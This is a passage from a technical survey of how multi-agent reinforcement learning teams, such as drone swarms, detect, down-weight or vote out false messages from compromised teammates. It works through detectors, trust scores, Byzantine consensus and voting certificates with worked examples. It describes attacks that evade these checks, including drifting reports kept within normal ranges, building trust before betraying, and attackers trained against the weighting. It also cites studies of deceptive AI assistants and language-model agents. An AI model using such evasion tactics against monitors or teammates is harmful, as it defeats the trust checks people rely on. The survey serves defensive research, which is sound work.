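The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged message. A reconstructor that returns genuine messages almost unchanged does little harm, but a filter that discards them removes information the team relies on. Xue and colleagues tested their filter only under attack, so their results do not show how much it harms a team that is not under attack.

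Counting flags over time makes a liar much easier to identify. In the attacked mission, the liar collects about 57 flags and each honest teammate about 3. If the errors are independent, a drone that acts only after 20 of a sender's messages have been flagged would almost never accuse an honest teammate. But the liar would influence the drone's decisions for about 21 steps before it acted, and a liar that attacks only at a few decisive moments would never reach the limit. The errors also may not be independent, since one unusual scene can cause a series of false alarms about the same drone.

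### Learning what normal messages look like

A filter that learns only from normal traffic needs no labels. Rudzītis and Chiumento built one for three simulated drones flying in a V formation (*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, 2025). They contrast it with the filter of Xue and colleagues, which learns to reverse specific manipulations its designers anticipated.

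The system recorded 100 normal flights and extracted about 60,000 sets of features, including how much a drone's report changes between steps and whether its movement matches its earlier velocity. A standard algorithm, Local Outlier Factor, then flags a report if it lies in a much emptier region than the normal reports nearest to it.

The filter replaces a flagged report with either the average of recent reports or a value that continues their trend. If a drone's last three reported positions were 10, 12 and 14, the average is 12 and the trend gives 16. Continuing the trend works well in steady flight but overshoots when the drone turns.

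Rudzītis and Chiumento measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are false with the share of false messages caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector using only features that track changes over time scored 0.997, and the best combination of features scored 0.999. Adding another group of features to that combination lowered the score to 0.699.

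An F1 score also depends on how common false messages are in the test. The detector with the assumed rates of 95 and 5 percent scores 0.83 in the attacked mission but only 0.05 across the 100 missions. Near-perfect scores for three drones in a simple formation therefore do not guarantee few false alarms in a long deployment.

An attacker could also keep each change within the normal range. If a compromised drone shifts its reported position by an extra 10 centimeters at every step, the report is 20 meters off after 200 steps, though no single change looks unusual. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in teams that are still learning, where false messages inside a filter's accepted range can systematically bias the result. It proposes that neighbors relay what they receive, so that an agent can compare copies that arrived by different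 routes. This exposes tampering on individual links, but it doesn't expose a compromised drone that sends everyone the same false message, because the copies agree.

### Comparing a message with a prediction

Herald, a module described in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, takes more context into account. Each receiver keeps a running summary of what the team has been doing and uses it to predict every teammate's next message. For each part of the message, a verifier compares how surprising the received value is with how uncertain the prediction was:

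$$S = -\log p(m), \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Each part can take 32 values. If the prediction gives them all equal probability, both $S$ and $H$ are 3.5, and the value received is not suspicious. If it gives one value a probability of 97 percent and a different one arrives, $S$ is about 6.9 and $H$ is only 0.24. The verifier then checks the message against those from other teammates, giving less weight to any that already look suspicious. Herald treats a rejected message as lost and replaces it with a prediction.

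The tests used a StarCraft team of six whose radio links lost 90 percent of genuine messages. Without an attack, Herald won 52.5 percent of battles, while the original team won 57.9 percent with perfect communication. The attacks changed parts of messages at random, replayed old messages, or used the receiver's internal state to choose the most disruptive changes. The last kind did the most damage. The verifier restored performance, even when attack rates were higher than in its training or the attacker had hijacked whole agents.

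Rejecting false messages did not always help the team. When an attack changed only 10 of a message's 33 parts, the team sometimes won more often without the verifier than with it, and more often than it did with no attack. The attacker's messages always arrived, while most honest ones were lost, so receiving a message that was two-thirds true was often better than receiving no message.

The tests also favored the verifier. Each verifier trained on labeled examples for a single kind of attack, but a deployed team would not know which attack to expect. Between half and five-sixths of the messages that arrived during training were false, so the verifier could be far too suspicious for a team that attackers seldom target. No attacker trained to get past the verifier. The most disruptive attack chose changes for their effect on the agent's action, without considering whether the verifier would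 accept them.

### Watching what teammates do

Other detectors look at actions instead of messages. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations and to notice when a teammate departs from the prediction. They found that the detector also limited the harm that attackers could do while trying to avoid detection.

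Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as a drone's velocity. The network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely normal actions vary around the mean. It scores an action $a$ with $d$ components as

$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

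If the predictions are accurate, normal behavior has an average score of $-d/2$ with a variance of $d/2$. For a velocity with two components, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 1. A procedure called CUSUM adds up departures from this average and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. An attack that lowers the score by 0.5 is too small to notice in a single step, but over 60 steps it adds up to 30, while independent random variation typically reaches about 8.

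The detector reached an AUC above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in four simulated tasks. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. But these attacks took control of an agent's actions. In Xue and colleagues' attack, the agent sending false messages acts normally, while the honest agent it misleads behaves strangely. A detector that monitors actions might therefore flag the misled agent.

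Murimi tried to detect compromised traffic lights by combining evidence from their behavior and from how they weight their communication links, and the results depended heavily on the attack. With 100 lights, the combined detector averaged an AUC of 0.905 when compromised lights always repeated one action, but only 0.571 when the attack inverted their observations. Another version was the best against inverted observations with 25 lights, with an AUC of 0.752, but its AUC fell to 0.388 with 100 lights, which is worse than guessing.

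The detector was also given the number of compromised lights and flagged exactly that many. In one of its best results, with 10 of 100 lights compromised, it had an F1 score of 0.76, so on average between two and three of the ten flagged lights were not compromised. Murimi then tried cutting the communication links to flagged lights. This did not meet the study's criteria for success in all conditions, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse.

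## Can agents learn how far to trust each message?

Agents can learn to give false messages less influence. This works well when a lie conflicts with what the receiver or its neighbors can see, but much less well when no other agent can check the report. Xue and colleagues' filter either passes a message unchanged or replaces it, so one wrong choice can leave a false message with its full influence. With weighting, the receiver multiplies each message's influence by a number between 0 and 1, so a doubtful message can still have a small effect.

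### Comparing a message with what nearby agents see

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, based such weights on the idea that nearby agents should see similar things. Each agent compresses its observation into a short list of numbers, with a margin of error for each, and sends the list to every agent in range. The receiver also knows each sender's relative position. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how strongly values at different places tend to agree, then predicts how similar the messages should be. The researchers fit this model to honest agents' observations, so they needed no examples of attacks.

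The receiver considers three explanations for each message:

- The sender is telling the truth, so its message should agree with those of its neighbors.
- The sender is telling a plausible lie. The message describes a realistic scene, but not the one in front of the sender.
- The sender is telling an implausible lie, and the message need not match any realistic scene.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the sender is truthful, which becomes the message's weight. The full method compares combinations of explanations for all agents in range. With one sender and only the plausible lie to consider, the weight is

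$$c = \frac{P(\text{truth})\,p(m \mid \text{truth})}{P(\text{truth})\,p(m \mid \text{truth}) + P(\text{lie})\,p(m \mid \text{lie})}$$

As an invented example, let each message be a single number for the brightness of the ground, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The receiver sees a brightness of 1.0. If its view has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the drone next to it, that drone should report about 0.9, give or take 0.44. With a prior chance of 10 percent that a message is a lie, the weights are:

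| Reported brightness | Weight, sender next to the receiver | Weight, sender too far away for any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 90% |
| −0.5 | 12% | 90% |

A brightness of −0.5 is ordinary and becomes suspicious only when it conflicts with the receiver's own view. The receiver has nothing to compare with a distant drone's report, so its trust in that report stays at the initial 90 percent whatever the report contains.

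Mitchell and colleagues tested their method against four kinds of attacker. A faulty agent sends wrong messages without any goal. A naive attacker has learned to mislead the team but doesn't know about the weighting. A cautious attacker knows that some check exists, so it keeps its messages within the normal range. An omniscient attacker trains against the exact weighting in use, which makes this an adaptive attack.

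In the first test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an airplane or a car. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not list.

| Weighting | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | – |
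| Each message judged on its own | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Messages compared with each other | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

Comparing messages almost eliminated the harm from naive and cautious attackers, and it did not hurt the team's performance when there was no attacker. The omniscient attacker still did serious damage, though less than an attacker could do to an undefended team.

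The receiver also has to assume a maximum number of liars. In a team of eight with two cautious attackers, accuracy was 57.8 percent when the receivers allowed for one liar and 74.8 percent when they allowed for two. Allowing for three when there was only one lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but it takes more computation because the number of combinations to compare rises from 17 to 577.

The second test used the grid coverage task in which Blumenkamp and Prorok had found that a selfish agent learns to lie. After 58 steps, the time in which six perfect agents could cover the whole area, an honest team had covered 71.9 percent without weighting and 70.4 percent with it. A naive selfish agent reduced coverage without weighting to 44.5 percent, about as much as an honest team covers without messages. Weighting raised it to 64.9 percent. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining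 gap to the selfish agent's movements, which no message filter can correct.

### ADMAC: one contribution per message

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, trained a network to estimate how reliable each message is. Their system, ADMAC, uses the receiver's memory as well as its current view. For example, a drone that has already searched a place and found nothing has good reason to doubt a message that puts the target there.

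Most policy networks mix messages in complicated ways, so halving the numbers in a message does not halve its effect. ADMAC's policy network instead computes a separate list of preferences, with one number per action, for the receiver's own view and for each message. It then adds up the lists:

$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, f_M(o_i, m_j), \qquad p_i(k) = \frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_l e^{v_i[l]}}$$

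Here $h_i$ is the receiver's memory of its observations, $o_i$ is its current observation, and $m_j$ is the message from agent $j$. The function $f_B$ gives the receiver's own preferences, and $f_M$ gives those that a message adds. A second network, the reliability estimator, computes the weight $w_{ij}$ from $h_i$, $o_i$ and $m_j$. The receiver chooses action $k$ with probability $p_i(k)$. Yu and colleagues proved that lowering a message's weight always reduces the probability of the action that the message favors most.

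Suppose a drone has to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Its own view gives "left" a preference of 1.0. Seven honest messages add 0.2 each, for a total of 2.4, and a liar gives "right" 3.0. At full weight, the liar wins, and the drone goes right with a probability of 65 percent. "Left" becomes the more likely choice only if the liar's weight $w$ satisfies

$$3.0\,w < 2.4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w < 0.8$$

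A larger claim lowers this threshold. If the liar gives "right" 12, its weight must be below 0.2, and if it gives 24, below 0.1. Doubting the honest messages also helps the liar. If the estimator gives each of them a weight of only 0.5, "left" totals 1.7, and the threshold for the original claim drops to 0.57.

A design can also limit a message's influence directly. The Herald module from *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* caps how much any one teammate's message can affect its check of another. ADMAC's formula has no such cap, although the numbers in its genuine messages always lie between −1 and 1.

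### How the estimator learns what is reliable

To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues label each message by its effect on the decision, rather than by whether an attacker has changed it. They define the best action as the one the receiver would most likely choose if nobody had tampered with the messages. A message is reliable if it gives this action a higher preference than its average across all actions. In the example, the best action is "left". The liar's message gives "left" 0 and "right" 3.0, so it is unreliable because 0 is below the average of 1.5. An honest message that favors "right" would also be labeled unreliable, while a false one that favors "left" would be labeled reliable.

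These labels suit weights that are meant to protect decisions, but they rely on the trained policy already choosing well. An honest message that could have corrected the policy's mistake is labeled unreliable.

For the training data, the researchers replaced a third of the messages with random ones and another third with messages designed to make the best action less likely. They tested the finished system on attacks it had not trained on: random noise, the most harmful of ten random messages, and two standard methods that use the network's gradients. Each message had up to a 30 percent chance of being false.

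Yu and colleagues measured how many steps teams of five agents needed to finish. They compared ADMAC with three alternatives: TarMAC, which has no defense; training under attack; and a defense by Sun and colleagues that relies on agreement between messages. ADMAC did best overall. Teams using the defense by Sun and colleagues were slow even without an attack, because it discouraged agents from acting on information that only one teammate had.

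The estimator's accuracy depended on the task. Recall is the share of messages in a class that the estimator finds, and precision is the share of messages it assigns to that class that belong there.

| Task | What the messages are for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodCollector | Telling a teammate where its food is | 90% | 86% |
| Predator-prey | Dividing up the search and sharing the position of a prey that does not move | 87% | 84% |
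| Treasure Hunt | Guiding teammates to a treasure that only the sender can locate | 79% | 76% |

The team did better still when the researchers replaced the estimator with a perfect one, which is possible only in a simulator. The improvement was larger where the real estimator was less accurate, so ADMAC's remaining weakness comes mostly from misjudging messages rather than from how it combines them.

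### Lies that stay close to the truth

In the brightness example, a drone that sees 0.9 but reports 0.3 keeps a weight of 89 percent. No filter that spares honest teams can rule this out, because a capable attacker can always make its messages more like honest ones. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue for judging a filter by the most damage an attack can do while getting past it. By that standard, their weighting helps considerably. The worst attack on the undefended picture-sorting team raised the loss (a measure of error that also penalizes confident mistakes) to 6.8 times its normal level, compared with only 1.3 times with weighting.

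In *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested careful liars among robots that share lists of detected objects. Their system, NeST-Bayes, records which robots report an object and which ones should see it but don't report it. A graph neural network turns this pattern into trust scores for the robots and the objects. Several liars report the same invented objects, so each one's neighbors seem to confirm its reports. The liars also hide real objects that no other robot has confirmed.

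NeST-Bayes could hardly tell these lying robots from honest ones. Of the robots it trusted, 86.5 percent were honest, compared with 85.1 percent when a team trusted every robot. But it did much better at judging individual objects. Of those it accepted, 97.0 percent were real, compared with 88.3 percent without any trust scores. A simple count of agreements and contradictions reached 95.5 percent, so the learned part added little here. The learned part helped more when 40 to 50 percent of the robots were hostile. Then, 89.1 percent of the robots NeST-Bayes trusted were honest, compared with 73.8 percent for the simple count.

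### A liar that behaves well until it matters

ADMAC and the Gaussian-process filter do not record which agents have sent false messages. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending honest messages first, but 20 false messages from an agent do not affect how either method treats its next one.

NeST-Bayes does keep a record, which makes delayed betrayal possible. Every robot starts with one point for good behavior ($\alpha$) and one for bad ($\beta$). At each step where neighbors can check its reports, the network gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the system updates

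$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + s, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1-s), \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A robot that scores 0.95 for 90 steps reaches a trust of 0.94. If it then starts lying so blatantly that it scores 0.05, its trust takes another 90 steps to fall to 0.5, the cutoff that Wang and colleagues use. Their trials lasted 100 steps, and none of their attackers tried to build trust first. If old evidence faded by 10 percent per step, trust would fall to 0.5 in about seven steps, but a known liar could regain trust just as fast.

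Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an attacker that exploits such a record. In their trivia game, three people and an AI assistant answered questions, and the people divided influence points according to whom they trusted. For ten rounds the assistant answered with a fixed accuracy of 75 percent. For the next 15 it decided when to lie using a model of how the players' trust changes, and when it lied it backed the most accurate player's wrong answer. Two versions of the attack, with different models of trust, harmed the teams. A drone's policy may not extend trust as people do, but an attacker could plan the same way against any trust rule it can predict.

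*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) studies how attackers can hide by choosing when to attack. In its model, each transmission gives the receiver a noisy trust reading between 0 and 1 that is lower on average during an attack. The receiver adds up the readings for each neighbor and ignores any neighbor whose total falls too far behind the highest one. The permitted gap must grow over time because the totals of honest neighbors also drift apart by chance.

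Akgün and colleagues proved that honest agents eventually classify all their neighbors correctly, but only if the malicious ones attack often enough. One allowed gap that fits their conditions is $n^{0.6}$ after $n$ steps. If an attack lowers the average reading by 0.4, a neighbor that attacks at every step falls behind by $0.4n$ on average and exceeds the gap after about 10 steps. A neighbor that attacks in a tenth of the steps falls behind by $0.04n$ on average and takes about 3,125 steps. If a neighbor attacks only once, the receiver may never notice.

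Their proof allows attackers to base each decision on what they did before. Other work on trust between robots, such as *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), assumes that trust readings are independent over time, and such an attacker can violate that assumption. Akgün and colleagues' model draws its readings from physical evidence such as radio signals, so it may miss a robot that reports a false sighting from its true position, as may the antenna method of Gil and colleagues.

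Evidence from teams of language models, which communicate in ordinary text, suggests that lying some of the time can benefit the liar. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), one agent in a repeated coordination game deceived the others about half of the time. Cooperation among the others fell from 97 to 48 percent over five rounds but did not collapse, and the deceiver earned 11 percent more than they did. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either earnings figure, so it may be due to chance.

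A record of past behavior is more useful when the team can survive the first corrupted message. The malicious agents in *AEP* (2026) behave normally until another agent contacts them, then return corrupted content. With 40 percent of agents malicious, a system that learns which agents to avoid suffered normalized harm of 0.035, compared with 0.350 and 1.000 for two systems that screened individual messages. Agents in the learning system eventually stopped contacting malicious ones. Learning whom to avoid would not help a drone team if a single false message at the wrong moment could ruin its mission.

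### The honest scout

In the weighting example, the eighth drone could instead be an honest scout that gives "right" 3.0 because it alone can see a cable across the left-hand route. Every number is the same as before, but a weight below 0.8 now makes a collision more likely than not. A receiver that only compares preferences cannot tell the two cases apart. It needs other evidence, such as the scout's record or a second look at the route.

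The Gaussian-process filter has the same problem. If the edge of a dark lake runs between two neighboring drones, an honest report of −0.5 gets a weight of 12 percent, the same as the lie. The model can learn how often such sharp edges occur, but it will still tend to give a report low weight in the rare cases where it is most informative. ADMAC's estimator was also least accurate in Treasure Hunt, where each agent knows something its teammates can't see. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less robust when messages carry unique information.

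Simply favoring messages that agree can be worse. When Mitchell and colleagues made agents use the median of their neighbors' messages instead of the sum, an honest team's coverage after 58 steps fell from 71.9 to 50.9 percent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in teams of language models that had to agree on a ranking. A saboteur did little damage, possibly because the discussion diluted its opinion, but that dilution also seems to keep the teams from making full use of an expert.

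NeST-Bayes treats a report that no other robot can check as neither true nor false and leaves its trust at 0.5. Under the system's formulas, that is just enough for the team to accept the reported object if it trusts the robot that reported it. The team can therefore accept objects that only the scout sees, but it will also accept objects that a trusted robot invents where no other robot is looking. Wang and colleagues plan to have robots seek additional views of uncertain objects. This could help the team confirm the scout's reports and expose false ones, but it would take time and pull robots away from their other work.

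### Training against the trust estimate

An attacker that knows how messages are weighted will look for the message with the largest product of weight and claim. In the weighting example, a claim of 3.0 with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.3 to "right", but a claim of 2.6 with a weight of 0.95 adds 2.47, which exceeds the 2.4 for "left".

The omniscient attacker of Mitchell and colleagues learned to make this kind of trade. In the coverage task, the team covered 56.5 percent of the area after 58 steps against this attacker, compared with 64.9 percent against the naive one. By the end of the test, the omniscient attacker had covered 31.0 percent of the area itself, while each honest agent had covered 13.4 percent on average. Switching off the weighting after this attacker had trained lowered the team's early coverage only slightly, to 52.6 percent. The weighting did little to suppress the false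 messages the team received, so it seems to have helped mainly by forcing the attacker to learn milder lies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that checking messages over time, or against the sender's behavior, would leave such an attacker fewer options.

There is less evidence for the other systems. Yu and colleagues used gradients to find harmful messages, but they do not say whether the calculation included the reliability estimator, and they did not train an attacker over many episodes to get past it. Wang and colleagues tested careful liars that considered which reports their neighbors would confirm or contradict, but did not train them against the network that computes the trust scores.

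If agents tell each other whom to trust, an attacker can lie about that too. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn to judge one another and share their judgments. With ten agents and truthful gossip, the cooperation level was 0.726. It fell to 0.47 in a preliminary test in which agents could manipulate the reputations they shared. The paper proposes a separate trust score for each neighbor's gossip, based on how well its earlier judgments matched later observations. However, an attacker could build up this score by gossiping accurately before it starts to lie.

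## What can voting over messages guarantee?

The median of a set of reports hardly moves when one of them is false. In the earlier example, a single false report of 90 pulled the average from 10 to 20. The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, stays at 10, and would do so even if the false report were a million.

Honest reports usually differ a little. Suppose they are 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. With an eighth report from the liar, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth values, so the liar can move it up to 11 or down to 9. If the drones that reported 4 and 6 start lying too, and all three liars report 90, the median rises to 15, still within the range of the honest reports. If the drone that reported 8 also starts reporting 90, the median jumps to 53.

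The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as liars send fewer than half of all reports, whatever values they send. This works only if the receiver counts each teammate once, so it depends on authenticated identities.

### Agreeing when some members lie

Taking the median of the messages it receives protects a single receiver. Drones choosing a common landing site must also agree with each other, and a lying drone can prevent this by sending different messages to different teammates. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it can misbehave in any way, including this one.

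Three drones are too few to cope with one such liar. Suppose A tells B to land in the north and C to land in the south. B and C then tell each other what A said, and C reports that A chose the south. B can't tell whether A sent two different messages or C is misquoting A.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives the classical conditions for larger teams. Honest agents can always agree if and only if the Byzantine agents make up less than a third of the team and number less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Nine drones that are all in contact can tolerate two Byzantine drones. A chain of four drones can't tolerate any, because removing one middle drone splits it. Digital signatures relax the one-third limit, since C could then show B the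 order that A signed.

### Discarding the extremes

Drones that only have to agree on a number, such as a heading, can use a simpler method called resilient consensus. In a common version, W-MSR, each drone repeatedly updates its number using those of its neighbors. $F$ is the number of lying drones the team is meant to withstand. As *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes, each drone discards the $F$ highest of the numbers above its own and the $F$ lowest of those below. If there are fewer than $F$ numbers on either side, it discards all the numbers on that side. It then moves to a weighted average of its own number and those that remain.

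*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) gives a short proof that discarding works for the trimmed mean, a closely related rule. Suppose an agent discards the $F$ highest values it receives, and one of the remaining values is still higher than every honest one. That value must come from a liar, and so must the $F$ discarded values, which are at least as high. That makes $F+1$ liars, which is impossible if there are at most $F$. The same argument applies to the lowest values.

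Staying within the honest range does not guarantee agreement. Suppose drones A to D are in a line again, with $F = 1$. A keeps reporting 90, while B, C and D start at 10, 12 and 14. B discards the 90 and moves toward C's 12. C receives one lower and one higher number, discards both and stays at 12. D receives only C's lower number, discards it and stays at 14. B, C and D all stay between 10 and 14, but C and D never agree.

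The honest drones' average also drifts from 12 to 12.7, because B uses C's value while C drops B's. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes this asymmetry as a weakness of trimming in teams that are still learning, since each agent decides independently which values to drop.

Whether W-MSR leads to agreement depends on the network. A network is $(r, s)$-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one of these holds:

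- Every member of one of the groups has at least $r$ neighbors outside its own group.
- At least $s$ agents in the two groups combined have that many neighbors outside their own group.

W-MSR withstands $F$ liars in the whole network if the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. If every agent may have up to $F$ liars among its neighbors, the network must be $(2F+1, 1)$-robust, according to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022).

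Nine drones that are all in contact with each other meet the first condition for up to four liars. The smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most four members, so each member has at least five neighbors outside the group. The limit on liars is higher than for Byzantine agreement because this condition assumes that a liar sends everyone the same value.

Even a well-connected network can fail to reach agreement when no drone sends false messages. For example, eight drones might form two groups of four, with each drone linked to the other three in its group and to one drone in the other group. An attacker would have to remove four drones to split this network. But if one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, each drone hears only one number that differs from its own and discards it, so the groups never agree. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that the network requirements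 for this kind of method may be hard to meet in practice, though it also mentions work that uses such a method to keep mobile robots in formation.

### Voting on actions instead of messages

Learned messages are harder to combine in this way, because the median of several learned messages may not mean anything. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the sum of the messages with their median, even a team of honest agents covered far less ground. Sun and colleagues therefore apply the vote to actions instead. Their method is called Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) because the policy sees only some of the messages, with the rest ablated, or removed.

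During training, all messages are honest, and at every step a base policy takes the drone's own history and $k$ messages chosen at random. The deployed drone runs the base policy on every subset of $k$ messages. With eight messages and $k = 2$, this gives 28 suggested actions, one for each pair. If the actions are discrete, such as "left" and "right", the drone takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component separately.

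AME trains only one network, so training takes no more compute than usual, but each decision takes 28 runs of that network. The messages must also share one format, because the base policy has to accept any $k$ of them.

The guarantee comes from counting subsets. An agent receives $N-1$ messages, of which $C$ are false. A subset is clean if it contains no false message and tainted if it contains at least one. For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be clean:

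$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The certificate guarantees that each component of the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets suggest. If the median were above the highest clean suggestion, at least half of all suggestions would also be above that suggestion, and they would all come from tainted subsets. This is impossible because fewer than half of the subsets are tainted.

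For discrete actions, the winner must have more votes than there are tainted subsets. If $u_{\max}$ is the winner's number of votes, the condition is

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

The winning action has more votes than the tainted subsets could cast, so at least one clean subset must have voted for it. The certificate guarantees that the drone takes an action that some clean subset would choose.

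For nine drones, the numbers are:

| Liars | Messages per subset ($k$) | Clean subsets | Clean majority | Votes a discrete action needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 35 of 56 | Yes | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 of 28 | Yes | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 of 56 | No | 37 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 of 28 | No | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 of 8 | Yes | 4 |

A subset size of 1 always gives a clean majority if fewer than half of the messages are false. But each vote then uses only one message, so the base policy can't, for example, combine bearings from two teammates to locate a target.

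The drone can check the vote count at every step without knowing who is lying, but it must assume a maximum number of liars. Sun and colleagues call the condition for discrete actions easy to satisfy when liars are a tiny share of the team, but it is demanding for nine drones with two liars. The liars can cast their 13 votes for other actions, so the winning action is sure to reach 14 votes only if at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs agree on it.

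### From safe actions to a guaranteed return

AME also guarantees a minimum return for discrete actions. If both conditions hold at every step, the drone's return can't fall below the lowest return that the base policy could get from randomly chosen subsets of messages when nobody is attacking.

That floor may be very low, because it allows for a run in which the base policy gets the least helpful pair at every step. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the floor by running the base policy in training. But an episode of FoodCollector has 200 steps, which allows $28^{200}$ sequences of pairs, so test runs would estimate the typical return well but almost certainly miss the worst one.

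The guarantee for continuous actions is

$$V_{\text{attacked}} \;\geq\; V_{\text{base}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V_{\text{attacked}}$ is AME's expected return under attack, $V_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy's without one, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest size a return can have. Both $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ compare two actions within the clean range. The first is the largest difference in immediate reward. The second measures how differently the two actions can affect the next state, from 0 for no difference to 2 for entirely different outcomes.

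This bound is too loose to be useful in many tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.02$, it subtracts at least $1.98\,V_{\max}$, which is almost the full range of possible returns. In a deterministic simulator, two slightly different accelerations always lead to different positions, so $\epsilon_P$ is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. The certificate for single actions does not have this problem.

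### Tests against learned attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME with $k = 2$ on FoodCollector and on InventoryManager, a task in which ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. Each distributor sees only the demand from its own customers and shares these figures with the others.

The experiments compared AME with an undefended policy and with adversarial training. In FoodCollector, adversarial training alternated between training the agent and training the attackers over ten rounds. The strongest attackers used reinforcement learning to minimize one victim's reward. Simpler attackers sent random values in FoodCollector, and in InventoryManager they shuffled the demand figures, swapped the highest with the lowest, or mirrored the figures around their average.

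When one or two agents sent false messages, AME earned about as much reward as it did without an attack, while the rewards of the other two policies dropped sharply. Adversarial training did no better than no defense. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent could not adapt to such large changes when any of its many messages might be false.

AME also did better than both alternatives with three liars, when only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean and the certificate no longer applies. Unlike the certificate for two liars, this result depends on how good the trained attackers were, since training may not find the most harmful attack.

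Another experiment tested AME with learned messages. Nine agents had to identify a handwritten digit, each moving a small window over the picture for five steps and sending messages of 32 numbers. Learned attackers badly misled the undefended and adversarially trained teams, but did much less harm to AME. AME performed well even when six of the eight messages were random, probably because random messages seldom push the vote in the same direction, whereas the certificate allows for adversarial messages that all do.

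Running every subset is impractical in large teams. An agent with 99 teammates and $k = 5$ would have to try about 71.5 million. Sun and colleagues therefore propose voting over a random sample of subsets, so the certificate holds only with some probability. With continuous actions and nine drones, two of which send false messages, a random sample of five message pairs has a majority without false messages only 57 percent of the time, and the chance of having one at all 200 steps is practically zero. In experiments, though, an agent that used a single random pair at each step still did far better under attack than an undefended one, because it ignored most messages, often including the false ones.

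### A clean choice can still be a bad one

The discrete certificate guarantees only that at least one clean subset chose the winning action. Suppose 13 of the 15 clean pairs choose "left" and two choose "right". If the liars can make all 13 tainted pairs choose "right", then "right" wins 15 votes to 13. The certificate still holds because two clean pairs chose "right", even though most clean pairs chose "left".

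A median can produce an action that no clean pair of messages supports. Suppose a drone can safely avoid a tower by turning 30 degrees left or right. Eight clean pairs give a left turn, seven give a right turn, and the liars make the 13 tainted pairs give straight ahead. When the 28 headings are sorted from left to right, the middle two are both straight ahead, so the drone hits the tower. The certificate still holds, because straight ahead lies between the two clean headings. Even without liars, a 14 to 14 split would have the same result, since the median would be the average of one left and one right turn. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the clean range can contain unsafe actions in extreme cases, but argue that it is usually safe. They give the example of driving at 45 miles per hour when clean messages suggest 40 or 50.

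Liars have more influence when actions have several components, because the median is taken separately for each one. Suppose eight clean pairs vote to hover, seven vote to fly northeast, and the tainted pairs vote to fly due east. The median eastward speed is full speed and the median northward speed is zero, so the drone flies due east, which no clean pair suggested. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) describes the same weakness in resilient consensus. Trimming each coordinate separately keeps the result inside a box around the honest values, but it can still fall outside their convex hull, which is a smaller region.

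The vote can override a correct warning even when every sender is honest. Suppose only one drone can see a cable across the left-hand route. Its message appears in only seven of the 28 pairs. If those seven pairs yield "right" and the other 21 yield "left", the receiving drone flies into the cable. The certificate still holds, because "left" has far more than the required 14 votes.

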